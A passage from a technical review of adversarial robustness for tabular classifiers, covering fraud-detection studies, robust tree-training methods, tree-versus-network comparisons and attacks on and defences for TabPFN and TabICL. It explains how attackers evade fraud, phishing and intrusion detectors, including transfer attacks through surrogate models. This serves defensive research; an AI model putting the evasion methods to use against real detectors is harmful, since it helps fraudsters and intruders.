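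An experiment on the bank-account data with an ensemble of boosted stumps (trees with a single split) confirms that both training and merging matter. With robust embeddings but no merging, accuracy under attack was 48.3%, about the same as with no defence. Merging raised it to 70.9% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 74.9% to 71.6%. Merging random embeddings didn't help. The main results for the stumps match those of a stronger merging setting that did worse on both scores (68.1% and 67.7%), so they understate what the method can do.

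Kireev and colleagues balanced all three datasets, so half the rows are fraud. As with the phishing data, this understates the cost of false alarms, because fraud is rare in practice. They acknowledge that in some applications, the drop in accuracy would lose more money than the attacks.

### Probabilities instead of mixtures

Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, handle categories by searching for probabilities instead of a single altered row. Their attacker can change a limited number of columns, whatever the price of each change. For every column, the attack keeps a probability for each possible value and adjusts these probabilities in four steps:

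1. Draw rows from the current probabilities. A technique called Gumbel-Softmax adds random noise and returns nearly one-hot values, through which gradients can pass.
2. Measure the network's average loss on these rows.
3. Subtract a penalty if the probabilities have moved too far from the original row, as a stand-in for counting changed columns.
4. Move the probabilities in the direction that raises the result, and repeat.

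The attack ends by drawing complete rows and keeping one that fools the model within the limit. In adversarial training, the network trains on rows drawn this way. These rows are much closer to real ones than Cat-PGD's mixtures, in which a feature can be 80% one category and 20% another.

Xu and colleagues tested the attack on intrusion-detection data with 20 columns and 1,103 possible values per column. With two changes allowed, the attack succeeded 80.5% of the time and took about 14 seconds, while a near-exhaustive search succeeded 81.2% of the time and took 2,028 seconds. With five changes, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time, compared with 91.2% for a greedy search.

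However, Xu and colleagues tested the defence only on text. It clearly beat earlier defences on news articles but did slightly worse on film reviews than a method designed for words. They say they left out the intrusion data because it has no more than 1,000 samples, but elsewhere in the paper they give its size as 242,467. It is therefore still unclear whether the training works on tables, and the intrusion data looks large enough to test this.

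*Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024) avoids generating attacks by adding a penalty to ordinary training that makes the network less sensitive to individual categorical columns. Accuracy under attack was 0.4% to 12.2% higher on average than with earlier robust training methods.

### Prices, linked columns and newer tests

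The work by Kireev and colleagues depends on prices that they estimated and, in some cases, changed. Any email domain costs $0.20 in the 2022 study, while prices range from $0.12 to infinity in the 2023 study. Both studies treat columns as independent. Kireev and colleagues say in the 2022 study that they avoid columns with mutual dependencies, but the home-loan data includes three that depend on each other. These columns record whether the applicant's registered region differs from the home region, whether it differs from the work region, and whether the home and work regions differ. If the first and third answers are "no", the second must be "no" too, so changing only the second, at a price of $100, produces an impossible row.

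*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems on the attack side. Its attack mines the relations between columns and replaces hand-set prices with an automatic measure of effort, based on how many columns change and by how much. The measure works for any table, but it doesn't account for an email address costing an attacker less than a card.

Fraud detection data also has relations between columns that can't be seen in a single row. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) uses real card payments at the fraud-detection company Feedzai. Many of the columns summarise a card's history, such as the total spent in the past hour. If that total is $1,200 and the attacker lowers the current payment from $100 to $50, the total must fall to $1,150. The attack used in training changes only what a fraudster controls, then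 updates the dependent columns, exactly where possible and with estimates elsewhere.

Melo and colleagues interviewed experts to set the attacker's cost for each change on a scale of 0 to 100. Faking a location costs 4, changing the payment amount costs up to 26, and switching to a new card costs 49. They then adversarially trained boosted trees in rounds, attacking only fraudulent payments. The trees lost 4% to 7% of their performance on ordinary payments. Without this training, moderate attacks lowered performance by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones left the model no better than guessing. Melo and colleagues describe the costs as illustrative, but this is the strongest evidence that cost-aware training can work with the linked columns of a real payment system.

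The newest benchmark, *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), still does not account for money. It tests adversarial training for neural networks on three datasets with written rules, using an attack that repairs rows as it runs and leaves fixed columns unchanged. It reports PR-AUC, which averages precision over all levels of recall.

| Data | Standard training, no attack | Standard training, under attack | Adversarial training, under attack |
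| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IEEE-CIS payments | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 |
| Lending Club loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| Sparkov, simulated card payments | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 |

Adversarial training helps on all three datasets, and most on the loan data. The network trained on IEEE-CIS hardly needed a defence, but in the 2023 study by Kireev and colleagues, changes to email, device and card type cut a random forest's accuracy on the same data from 83.6% to 48.0%.

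Zeng and colleagues attribute their result to the useful information being in columns the attacker can't change. A likelier reason is the attack budget, which lets each encoded column move by at most 0.1. For a feature such as card type, the current category can fall only from 1 to 0.9 and the others can rise only to 0.1, so the repair step, which keeps the largest value, always restores the original category. Zeng and colleagues describe their budget as a stress test and leave monetary costs to future work.

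## Tree ensembles: robust training and the comparison with neural networks

The robust embeddings in the fraud studies make tree ensembles harder to attack without changing how the trees are grown. Other researchers have changed the tree-growing algorithm. Most organisations that classify tabular data already use tree ensembles, so a hardened neural network is worth adopting only if trees can't match it.

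### Why a tree has no useful gradient

A decision tree puts a row through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the debt ratio at least 0.5?", until the row reaches a *leaf*, which holds the prediction. Every row in the same leaf gets the same output, so a tiny change to a row has no effect unless it moves a feature across a threshold, and then the output jumps. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the thresholds, so PGD and CAPGD have no direction to follow. Ensembles have the same problem because they add up the outputs of many trees.

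Adversarial training doesn't carry over to trees either. A network updates all its weights at every step, while the usual tree algorithm chooses one split at a time and never revises it. In 2016, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph tried a workaround for boosting, which adds trees one by one to correct the errors of the earlier ones. In each round, they attacked the current model and added the attacked rows to the training data. The resulting model resisted attacks that change few columns, but it was weaker than an undefended model against attacks that spread small changes over many columns. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, suggest this happens because the first trees are trained without the attacks found in later rounds and stay in the final model.

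Tree ensembles can be attacked even though they have no gradient. The 2016 work also formulated the attack as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem that a solver can solve exactly, to find the smallest change that fools the ensemble. Chen and colleagues ran this attack on an ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees that tells handwritten 2s from 6s, and found that shifting each pixel by at most 0.064 on a 0-to-1 scale was enough, on average, to fool it.

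### The robust split rule

To choose a split, the ordinary algorithm tries every column and threshold and scores how well each pair separates the classes. A common score is the *Gini impurity*, the probability that two random draws from the same side belong to different classes, averaged over the two sides. With two equally common classes, it is 0 for a perfect split and 0.5 for a useless one.

Chen and colleagues keep this procedure but let an attacker put any row whose value lies within ε of the threshold on either side of the split. The robust rule scores each split under the worst placement of these rows, then picks the split with the best score.

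Take eight invented loans, with both columns scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1.

| Loan | Outcome | Debt ratio | Late payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | repaid | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 2 | repaid | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| 3 | repaid | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 4 | repaid | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 5 | default | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 6 | default | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| 7 | default | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| 8 | default | 0.58 | 0.90 |

The ordinary algorithm splits on the debt ratio at 0.50, which separates the classes perfectly. But all eight loans lie within 0.1 of that threshold. An attacker who moves each loan across it makes the model misclassify all eight, and moving them all to the same side raises the impurity to 0.5.

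A split on late payments at 0.50 is less accurate. It puts three repaid loans and one default on the left, and one repaid loan and three defaults on the right, so the impurity is 1 − 0.75² − 0.25² = 0.375. But the nearest loan is 0.25 from the threshold, so no allowed change can move any loan across it. The other candidate splits all have a worst-case impurity of 0.5, so the robust algorithm chooses the split at 0.50. This split classifies six of the eight loans correctly, with or without an attack.

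Finding the worst placement is hard because k rows near the threshold have 2ᵏ possible placements. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues check only four: leave the rows alone, move them all left, move them all right, or move each to the opposite side. They built this method into XGBoost. The table compares ordinary and robust training by the smallest change that fools the model, which the exact attack finds. The size of a change is its largest shift in any one column.

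| Data | Accuracy, ordinary → robust | Average smallest change, ordinary → robust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 96.4% → 97.8% | 0.201 → 0.406 |
| Diabetes | 77.3% → 78.6% | 0.047 → 0.114 |
| ijcnn1 | 98.0% → 95.9% | 0.031 → 0.037 |
| cod-rna | 96.5% → 88.0% | 0.034 → 0.054 |

Robust training does not seem to reduce accuracy on the two medical datasets, but the gains in accuracy amount to about two test rows each. The results are worse on the larger datasets. On cod-rna, a genetics dataset, robust training lowers accuracy by 8.5 points and only slightly increases how far an attacker must move an input to change the prediction.

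### Guarantees for boosted stumps and trees

Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, calculate a guarantee for each row. If the calculation succeeds, no change of up to ε per column can flip the prediction. An average distance doesn't show how many rows are robust at a given ε, and accuracy under an attack like CAA is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

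The idea is easiest to see with stumps, which are trees with a single split. Suppose a model adds up the outputs of the three stumps below and flags a loan when the total is above 0.

| Question | Output if yes | Output if no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debt ratio at least 0.50? | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Debt ratio at least 0.60? | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Income at least 0.45? | −0.6 | +0.3 |

An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.55 and an income of 0.30 scores 1.7. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can move the debt ratio anywhere from 0.45 to 0.65. The two debt stumps add up to −0.1 below 0.50, 1.4 between 0.50 and 0.60, and 0.6 above that. Income can't rise past 0.40, so its stump always gives +0.3. The worst total is −0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2, so the model flags the loan whatever the attacker does. The calculation is exact because each stump uses a single column, which lets us find each column's worst case separately.

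Full trees combine columns, and an exact answer for a large ensemble takes too long to compute. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore take the worst leaf that the attacker can reach in each tree and add these up. The sum is pessimistic, since the attacker may not be able to reach all those leaves at once. For the three stumps, it is −0.5 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.6, which gives no guarantee, because it combines leaves that require a debt ratio both below 0.50 and above 0.60. In training, each new tree minimises the loss under this pessimistic assumption, and a pruning step removes splits that don't help.

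The table shows the three non-image datasets from the experiments. Each cell gives accuracy without an attack, then accuracy under the strongest possible attack, found with the exact method.

| Data and ε | Ordinary boosted trees | Attacked rows added in each round | Robust splits (Chen and colleagues) | Andriushchenko and Hein |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 99.3% → 19.0% | 100% → 73.0% | 99.3% → 86.9% | 99.3% → 93.4% |
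| Diabetes, 0.05 | 77.3% → 44.8% | 73.4% → 53.2% | 77.9% → 59.7% | 72.7% → 64.3% |
| cod-rna, 0.025 | 96.6% → 62.4% | 89.1% → 75.2% | 89.8% → 75.8% | 93.1% → 78.7% |

Training on attacked rows was the weakest of the three defences on all three datasets. Andriushchenko and Hein argue that it makes little sense for trees, because an attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while their quick calculation gives an upper bound. On their own trees, that upper bound was always within half a point of the exact answer.

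The diabetes result is weaker than it looks. About 65% of the people in that dataset don't have diabetes, so a model that always predicted "no diabetes" would do as well as the best robust trees under attack.

Guarantees of this kind also hold under feature constraints, because the calculation already covers every valid row within the budget. They hold for an L2 budget of the same size too, since the L2 ball fits inside the box. A guaranteed score is therefore a lower bound on robustness under constraints, while CAA's score is an upper bound. The lower bound may be well below the true value, because it counts attacks that could never happen. The guarantees don't cover changes of category, because the method assumes continuous columns and a box with ε = 0.3 never reaches from one category to another.

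### GROOT: faster training and one-sided attackers

Most attackers on tabular models want one particular mistake, and they can often change a column's value in only one direction. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) presents GROOT, a tree-growing algorithm that takes both into account. For each column, the user specifies whether the attacker can raise the value, lower it, move it by a set distance or not change it at all. The user can also specify that attackers change only malicious rows, and what share of attackers will try to do so.

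GROOT replaces the search for the worst placement with a formula. A split tells the tree nothing if both classes are divided between the two sides in the same proportions, so this is what the attacker aims for. When only malicious rows move, the number to put on the left is

x = N₁ × L₀ / N₀ − L₁

Here N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of malicious and harmless rows at the node, and L₁ and L₀ are the numbers of each that are certain to be on the left. Suppose a node holds eight harmless emails, four on each side of a threshold, and eight spam emails. One spam email is certainly on the left, three are certainly on the right, and four sit just to the right of the threshold. The formula gives x = 8 × 4/8 − 1 = 3. After three spam emails move, each side holds four of each kind. This raises the impurity from 0.42, at which the split looked somewhat useful, to 0.5.

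The formula takes the same time however many rows lie near the threshold, so GROOT's training time grows with the amount of data at the same rate as ordinary tree training. Vos and Verwer found it about 100 times faster than TREANT, an earlier method that lets users write detailed attack rules and relies on a general-purpose solver. Categorical columns are the exception, because GROOT tries every way of dividing the categories into two groups, which is infeasible for a column with hundreds of values, such as an email domain.

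Vos and Verwer compared single trees at most four levels deep on 14 datasets, with an attacker who could move every column of every row by 0.1. Averaged over the datasets, accuracy under attack was 55.9% for ordinary trees, 74.9% for the robust splits of Chen and colleagues, 76.6% for TREANT and 76.9% for GROOT. On spam emails, GROOT raised accuracy under attack from 34.0% to 87.4%. They show clean accuracy only as an average in a chart, where all four methods do well.

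Some of the scores come from trees that may have learned very little. TREANT has the best accuracy on a set of 540 climate simulations, 91.5%, but always predicting that a simulation ran to completion would score the same. On the blood-donation data, all four methods score 76% to 77%, and always predicting the more common class would score 76%. Plain accuracy does not reveal this problem, just as robust accuracy did not reveal that some networks in TabularBench made nearly constant predictions.

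The published version, by Vos and Verwer (2021), adds random forests and reports training times of seconds to minutes, where earlier methods could take hours. Their later paper, *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, used solvers to find the best possible robust tree and found that existing quick methods come close to it. The paper also shows that if an attacker can move a harmless row and a malicious row to the same point, no classifier can get both right. Counting such pairs gives an upper limit on any model's accuracy under attack.

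### Cost-aware trees for security

Spammers can register a new domain more cheaply than they can rent a new server, and malware authors can remove a Microsoft signature far more easily than they can add one. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019, a different team from the one that proposed the robust split rule) builds such knowledge into training. An expert rates the cost of raising and of lowering each column as negligible, low, medium or high. Each rating corresponds to a distance, longer for lower costs, and a row counts as movable if it can cross the threshold within that distance.

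They illustrate this with six data points and a column whose values are easier to lower than to raise. The ordinary split is 100% accurate before an attack but only 67% accurate after it. The robust split misclassifies one point, so it is 83% accurate with or without an attack.

The training algorithm searches for the worst placement by taking the movable rows one at a time and putting each on whichever side makes the split worse. This found a more damaging placement than the four-case shortcut 93% of the time. With equal limits on every column, fooling boosted trees trained this way required a change 2.78 times as large as for ordinary trees and 1.25 times as large as for the earlier robust splits. For random forests, the factors were 3.52 and 1.7.

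Yizheng Chen and colleagues mainly tested their method on a detector of spam links on Twitter. They trained 19 models with different cost settings, and the best one raised the cost of evasion by a factor of 10.6 compared with ordinary training. It was also more accurate, raised fewer false alarms and was costlier to evade than the model trained using robust splits with equal limits. Allowing larger changes in training usually lowered accuracy and raised false alarms without reliably adding robustness, so the settings need tuning. The researchers measured cost using their own ratings, not money, and designed the attack around the same ratings, so the gain will be different if spammers' real costs are different.

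### Undefended trees and networks under the same attack

All of these studies compare trees with other trees, but *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, from the Luxembourg group, compares trees with networks. The group ran CAA, with its usual budget of 0.5, against undefended versions of a random forest, XGBoost and the five TabularBench networks. The table gives each model's recall without an attack and under CAA, and its MCC without an attack.

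| Model | Loans: recall | Loans: MCC | Phishing: recall | Phishing: MCC | Intensive care: recall | Intensive care: MCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 0.256 | 95.9% → 48.3% | 0.903 | 49.3% → 11.0% | 0.438 |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 0.261 | 97.4% → 16.3% | 0.938 | 80.4% → 35.7% | 0.405 |
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 0.244 | 93.3% → 56.9% | 0.839 | 77.6% → 63.6% | 0.363 |
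| RLN | 68.1% → 0.0% | 0.253 | 94.4% → 10.6% | 0.891 | 77.5% → 60.9% | 0.377 |
| VIME | 67.1% → 2.8% | 0.249 | 92.5% → 47.1% | 0.856 | 72.3% → 50.3% | 0.387 |
| TabTransformer | 70.2% → 5.6% | 0.252 | 93.6% → 8.3% | 0.880 | 75.5% → 46.0% | 0.385 |
| TabNet | 67.5% → 0.3% | 0.260 | 93.4% → 9.1% | 0.892 | 79.7% → 5.5% | 0.367 |

On all three datasets, STG is the hardest model to fool but has the lowest MCC, and a tree ensemble has the highest. The difference in MCC is tiny on loans but larger on phishing, where STG flags about 9% of legitimate addresses and XGBoost about 4%.

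The random forest's 11.0% on the intensive-care data partly reflects its high threshold for predicting death. It predicts death for only about 5% of the patients who survive, compared with about 19% for XGBoost and 22% for STG, but it also misses half of the deaths before any attack. The attack then flips its predictions for 78% of the patients it did flag. A forest with a lower threshold would start with higher recall, and the attack might flip fewer of its predictions, but the experiment doesn't include one.

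### Why the attack is weaker against trees

CAPGD, the gradient half of CAA, can't run on a random forest or XGBoost, so CAA attacks the trees with only its evolutionary search and the networks with both methods. This matters on the loan data, where CAPGD alone cut RLN's recall from 68.1% to 0.2%. The tree scores depend on whether 100 generations of search are enough. In the group's tests, changing the search length had the largest effect on the phishing data and the two tree models.

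A second experiment shows the problem more directly. The group tested the attacked rows made for one model on the others. The random forest caught only 6.5% of defaults on rows made to fool VIME and 7.8% on rows made for RLN, compared with 27.5% under the search aimed at the forest itself. The forest therefore ranked second on loans only because that search was weak, and its real recall under attack is at most 6.5%. XGBoost's score hardly changes (10.2% with VIME's rows, 10.3% with its own). On phishing and intensive care, the search aimed directly at each tree model was the strongest attack on it.

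An attacker can try to fool a tree ensemble by training a neural network on similar data and using its gradient to alter the rows. An evaluation of tree ensembles should include this attack, which takes little extra computation once the attacked rows exist.

The exact attack from 2016 would be better still. The rules for the phishing and intensive-care data are linear or "if" rules, which a mixed-integer program could include as extra conditions, but the loan formula would not fit because it contains products and powers. Yizheng Chen and colleagues note that the exact attack can take up to an hour per row, so an evaluator could probably run it on only a sample of rows.

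The weaker attack overstates the trees' robustness, so it can't explain why STG beats them. But it does mean that the trees' small leads over the other networks are weak evidence of greater robustness, as with XGBoost's 10.3% against TabTransformer's 5.6% on loans.

### Why STG may resist better

The Luxembourg group gives no reason for STG's lead, so this explanation is conjecture. STG's open gates may happen to be on columns that the attacker can't change, or can change only by using much of the perturbation budget, which would limit the attack. Dropping the other columns would also lower accuracy somewhat, which fits STG's low MCC.

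Attacks transferred between models support the same conclusion, since rows that fool other models rarely fool STG. On the loan data, they lower STG's recall from 66.0% to between 59.8% and 65.1%, whereas rows made to attack VIME cut RLN's recall to 7.6% and TabNet's to 9.3%. STG seems to rely on different information from the other models.

Using few columns isn't enough to make a network robust, because RLN is also sparse and the attack fooled it on every loan it had flagged correctly. Which columns a network keeps probably matters more than how many. The noise in STG's gates during training may also help by discouraging the network from relying on exact values.

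Part of the lead could also come from the attack failing to find adversarial examples. On phishing, CAPGD alone left STG at 71.5%, and adding the search lowered this to 56.9%, so the gradient is a poor guide to STG's weak points. The earlier tests, in which STG's score rose with a larger attack budget, suggest that the full attack, CAA, also misses some of them.

A simple way to separate these explanations would be to train XGBoost on only the columns that STG keeps, then attack it. If XGBoost became as robust as STG, STG's protection would come from the choice of columns, and a defender could get it without a neural network.

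### Hardened trees against hardened networks

For a defender, the most important comparison is between robustly trained trees and adversarially trained networks under the same feature constraints. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* includes adversarially trained networks, but its two tree models have no defence. Andriushchenko and Hein compared robust trees with networks on images because they knew of no established tabular datasets for robust networks. Their trees had a guaranteed error of 12.5% on handwritten digits, compared with 8.1% to 26.9% for three networks trained for guarantees. On small colour photographs, the guaranteed error was 74.7% for the trees and 68.0% for the best network.

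The closest evidence on tabular data favours trees. It comes from the retrained random forest in the REPLICANT malware experiments and the boosted trees with robust embeddings in Kireev and colleagues' fraud experiments. But the malware study used retraining, which is weaker than full adversarial training for a network, and the fraud study treated the columns as independent.

Robust splits have a related limit because each split uses only one column. A method like GROOT can account for a column that is fixed or can only rise, but it cannot express that total debt equals mortgage plus card debt. The trees then defend against rows that break this rule and may lose accuracy without any benefit. Adversarial training with plain PGD also defends against such rows, yet it worked well for TabTransformer and RLN on the loan data, so the limit may not be serious. A good first test would be to train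 GROOT forests on the TabularBench loan data, with the 19 fixed columns marked as fixed, and attack them with both the search and the rows made for VIME.

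## TabPFN and TabICL: hardening models that learn from context

Trees and ordinary neural networks learn a task by fitting their parameters to its rows. A *tabular foundation model* is a transformer trained once, on synthetic tables, after which its weights stay fixed. To classify new loans, a user gives the model those loans along with some whose outcomes are known (the *context*), and the model returns predictions without further training. This is *in-context learning*, which also lets a language model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

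TabPFN, from Prior Labs, and TabICL are two of the best-known models of this kind. TabPFN was pre-trained on millions of synthetic datasets, according to *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026). The developers generated the tables for the first version from random neural networks and random causal models, in which some columns depend on others. The second version, TabPFNv2, accepts up to 10,000 context rows and 500 columns. TabICL's stated limit is 500,000 rows, but the Luxembourg group could not run it with more than 10,000.

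### How the context becomes a prediction

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that simple rules can reproduce most of what these models do. TabPFNv2 behaves like a weighted vote, in which each context row's label counts in proportion to the attention the row gets in one late layer. The largest single weight averages 0.925, so a few rows usually decide the result. When the researchers forced attention in that layer to be uniform, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always predicting the most common class.

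TabICLv2, the successor to TabICL, works more like a comparison of averages. It turns each row into a list of numbers and assigns a new row to the class whose average list is nearest. This rule alone reaches an accuracy of 0.854, compared with 0.864 for the full model.

In both TabPFN and TabICL, the context is part of the classifier, so changing a context row moves the decision boundary without retraining. This gives defenders a new way to harden the model, but it also lets attackers target the context.

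### Undefended models under CAA

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tests TabPFNv2 and TabICL with the same attack and budget (ε = 0.5) as TabularBench. The attacker knows the weights and the context but can change only the row to be classified. The botnet and malware data have too many columns for these models, so the study uses the other three datasets. The table gives critical-class recall in per cent.

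| Model and attack | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabPFNv2, no attack | 59.7 | 97.1 | 70.7 |
| TabPFNv2, CAPGD | 22.4 | 47.6 | 49.2 |
| TabPFNv2, CAA | 9.0 | 25.2 | 30.8 |
| TabICL, no attack | 59.6 | 96.7 | 75.5 |
| TabICL, CAPGD | 18.5 | 82.9 | 38.2 |
| TabICL, CAA | 10.2 | 20.2 | 30.5 |

The group concludes that these models are significantly more vulnerable than specialised models. This holds against STG, which keeps 52.6% on loans, but the foundation models are about as robust as undefended XGBoost, and they beat the other four networks on loans.

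TabICL looks robust on phishing under CAA's gradient attack alone, with 82.9% accuracy, but the evolutionary search then cuts this to 20.2%, which is a good argument for using both. Even 20.2% probably overstates its robustness. The standard attack runs the search for 100 generations, and both models' robust accuracy on phishing more than halved when the search ran for 200 generations instead of 50.

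A larger context does not reliably improve robustness. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 rows raised TabPFNv2's robust accuracy slightly on phishing and intensive care but lowered it sharply on loans. The group suggests that the drop came from overfitting to a small sample, since the loan data has 915,000 training rows, but this is hard to reconcile with the smaller contexts doing better.

### Attacks that transfer

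An attacker may know which foundation model a lender uses, since the weights are often public, but not which rows are in the model's context. The group simulated this by crafting adversarial rows against a copy of the model with a different context, then testing them on the original. The table gives the percentage of critical-class rows that the original still classified correctly.

| Context in the attacker's copy | TabPFNv2, loans | TabICL, loans | TabPFNv2, intensive care | TabICL, intensive care |
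| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly the same | 9.2 | 10.1 | 30.8 | 30.5 |
| 10,000 other rows from the same data | 32.6 | 27.9 | 35.4 | 40.3 |
| A tenth of the real context | 46.0 | 43.4 | 36.9 | 50.4 |

Keeping the context secret seems to help on loans, at least against an attacker who copies the foundation model. (The group writes that other rows from the same data work better for the attacker than the exact context, but its numbers show the opposite.) However, an attacker can do better without the context by making rows to fool VIME, an ordinary network trained on the full loan data. These rows left TabPFNv2 at 9.9% and TabICL at 8.8%, about as much damage as an attack with full access to the model.

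Rows made to attack other models were also more effective than the direct attack on phishing, and those made to attack RLN left TabICL at 17.5%. TabICL's real robustness is therefore at most 8.8% on loans and 17.5% on phishing.

Foundation models are also convenient substitutes for the target because an attacker needs only a modest number of labelled rows and no training, but their effectiveness varies. On the intensive-care data, adversarial rows made for TabICL cut XGBoost's recall from 80.4% to 56.7%, a larger drop than rows made for any other model caused, except XGBoost itself. On loans, rows made for TabPFNv2 left a random forest with 30.8% recall, while rows made for VIME left it with 6.5%. Rows made for either foundation model barely reduced STG's recall of loan defaults, from 66.0% to 65.0%.

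### Newer versions

These results are for old versions. Prior Labs released TabPFN-3 in May 2026 and TabPFN-3.5 in September, according to its *Changelog* (2026). TabPFN-3.5 handles a million rows and ranks first on seven accuracy benchmarks in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), ahead of tuned trees and other foundation models. None of the seven includes an attack, and no test of TabPFN-3 or TabPFN-3.5 against a constrained attack seems to have appeared by December 2026. The recommended limit is now 6,000 columns, so the botnet data, with 756, would fit.

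The old results may not carry over to TabPFN-3.5, which encodes each value with sine and cosine functions. Prior Labs chose these functions because they capture small differences better. That may improve accuracy but also help attacks that make small changes to the input, though this is a guess until someone runs such an attack.

TabPFN-2.5 is the newest version with an evasion test. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) compared it with TabICL and XGBoost on two network-intrusion datasets in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*. They trained a small neural network to imitate each model's output probabilities, attacked that network with a form of PGD, and tested the attacked rows on the real model. They also added random noise of the same size as a control and reported the difference between the attack's and the noise's success rates.

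On the N-BaIoT dataset, the attack succeeded more often than random noise by up to 54 percentage points against TabPFN-2.5 and up to 52 points against XGBoost. On the other dataset, CIC-IDS2017, the gap for TabICL was 35 points at the smallest budget but under one point at the largest, because random noise fooled the model almost as often as the attack did. Few other studies of tabular attacks include this comparison with noise, which shows that a high success rate does not always mean the attack works better than random changes.

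Nassiri and colleagues let the attack change every column and enforced no relations between columns. Their results therefore show that TabPFN-2.5 is sensitive to small changes, but not that an attacker could exploit this with real traffic.

### Hardening the weights or the context

The Luxembourg group tested two defences. Write C for the context rows with their labels, and h(x | C, θ) for the model's prediction on row x with context C and weights θ. *Adversarial fine-tuning* (AFT) keeps the context clean and adjusts the weights:

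minimise over θ the average, over rows (x, y), of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(h(x + δ | C, θ), y) ]

*Adversarial in-context learning* (AICL) keeps the weights fixed and looks for changes δ* to the context rows, whose labels stay the same:

minimise over allowed δ* the average, over rows (x, y), of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(h(x + δ | C + δ*, θ), y) ]

In practice, AFT runs like this, for up to 20 epochs:

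1. Shuffle the labelled rows and divide them into equal parts.
2. Set one part aside as rows to classify, and use the others as the context.
3. Attack the rows set aside, within a distance of 0.3.
4. Classify the attacked rows, and update the weights to reduce the loss.
5. Repeat with each of the other parts, then reshuffle for the next epoch.

AICL replaces step 4. It puts the attacked rows back into the context with their correct labels, so the attack on the next part (the group used five) runs against a context that already contains them. Each new attack starts from the clean version of a row, so the changes don't build up beyond 0.3 over the epochs. A fixed mask sets which rows the method may alter.

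The AICL objective is to find the context changes that *minimise* the loss. The algorithm approaches this indirectly, using an attack to generate rows that maximise the loss, in the hope that these rows, correctly labelled, are the ones the context was missing.

The voting rule shows why this could work. Suppose an attacker alters a loan that will default so that it looks safe, and TabPFNv2 gives 0.8 of its attention to similar loans that were repaid and 0.2 to defaults. The model passes the loan. Now the defender adds another default to the context, altered to sit in almost the same place and still labelled "default". If that row takes half of the attention, the others share the remaining half, so the vote for default becomes 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and the model flags the loan. It would also flag an honest borrower with the same figures, so this defence could reduce accuracy on ordinary data.

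### What hardening gained

The table gives robust accuracy under CAA, in per cent. Each defence appears with the attack that generated its training rows.

| Defence | TabPFNv2: loans | Phishing | Intensive care | TabICL: loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.0 | 25.2 | 30.8 | 10.2 | 20.2 | 30.5 |
| AICL with CAA | 41.2 | 69.4 | 51.5 | 39.6 | 75.6 | 54.7 |
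| AICL with CAPGD | 14.7 | 25.9 | 42.5 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 50.3 |
| AFT with CAA | 12.0 | 31.2 | 31.1 | 20.4 | 22.6 | 32.2 |
| AFT with CAPGD | 12.8 | 31.8 | 25.7 | 4.3 | 16.8 | 14.8 |

AICL with CAA is clearly the best defence in every column. The gains from fine-tuning are small, and fine-tuning with CAPGD made TabICL worse on all three datasets.

AICL with CAPGD can give only narrow protection. On the phishing dataset, it lets TabPFNv2 detect 94.7% of phishing addresses under CAPGD. That falls to 25.9% when the attack adds an evolutionary search, almost the same as with no defence. The group states that AICL beats fine-tuning in all cases, but here fine-tuning with either attack did better.

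This also casts some doubt on the headline scores. AICL with CAA was tested against the same attack that produced its context, with a larger budget but otherwise similar settings. The group doesn't report how the hardened models do against a longer search or against rows made for other models, though both were more effective than the standard attack on some undefended models. The scores of 69.4% and 75.6% on phishing could fall a long way under either one.

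The evidence against fine-tuning is also limited. The group used only one learning rate, 0.000001, which is very small. If fine-tuning also used five parts, 20 epochs would give only about 100 updates, and the AdamW optimiser changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each update. The weights still changed enough to affect predictions, since fine-tuning with CAPGD lowered TabICL's recall on unattacked intensive-care patients from 75.5% to 54.6%. But a longer run or a higher learning rate might do better.

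With CAPGD, the two methods take about the same computing time: each took about two hours for TabPFNv2 on the loan data and more than five on the intensive-care data. The search accounts for over 90% of the resources CAA needs, so the version of AICL that works, which uses CAA, must take much longer. It also has to run again for every new task, which removes part of the reason for using a foundation model.

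### The cost on ordinary data

AICL costs little on unattacked rows. The table gives the MCC on the whole test set before and after AICL with CAA.

| Model | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabPFNv2 | 0.254 → 0.250 | 0.928 → 0.906 | 0.430 → 0.425 |
| TabICL | 0.255 → 0.254 | 0.928 → 0.914 | 0.420 → 0.394 |

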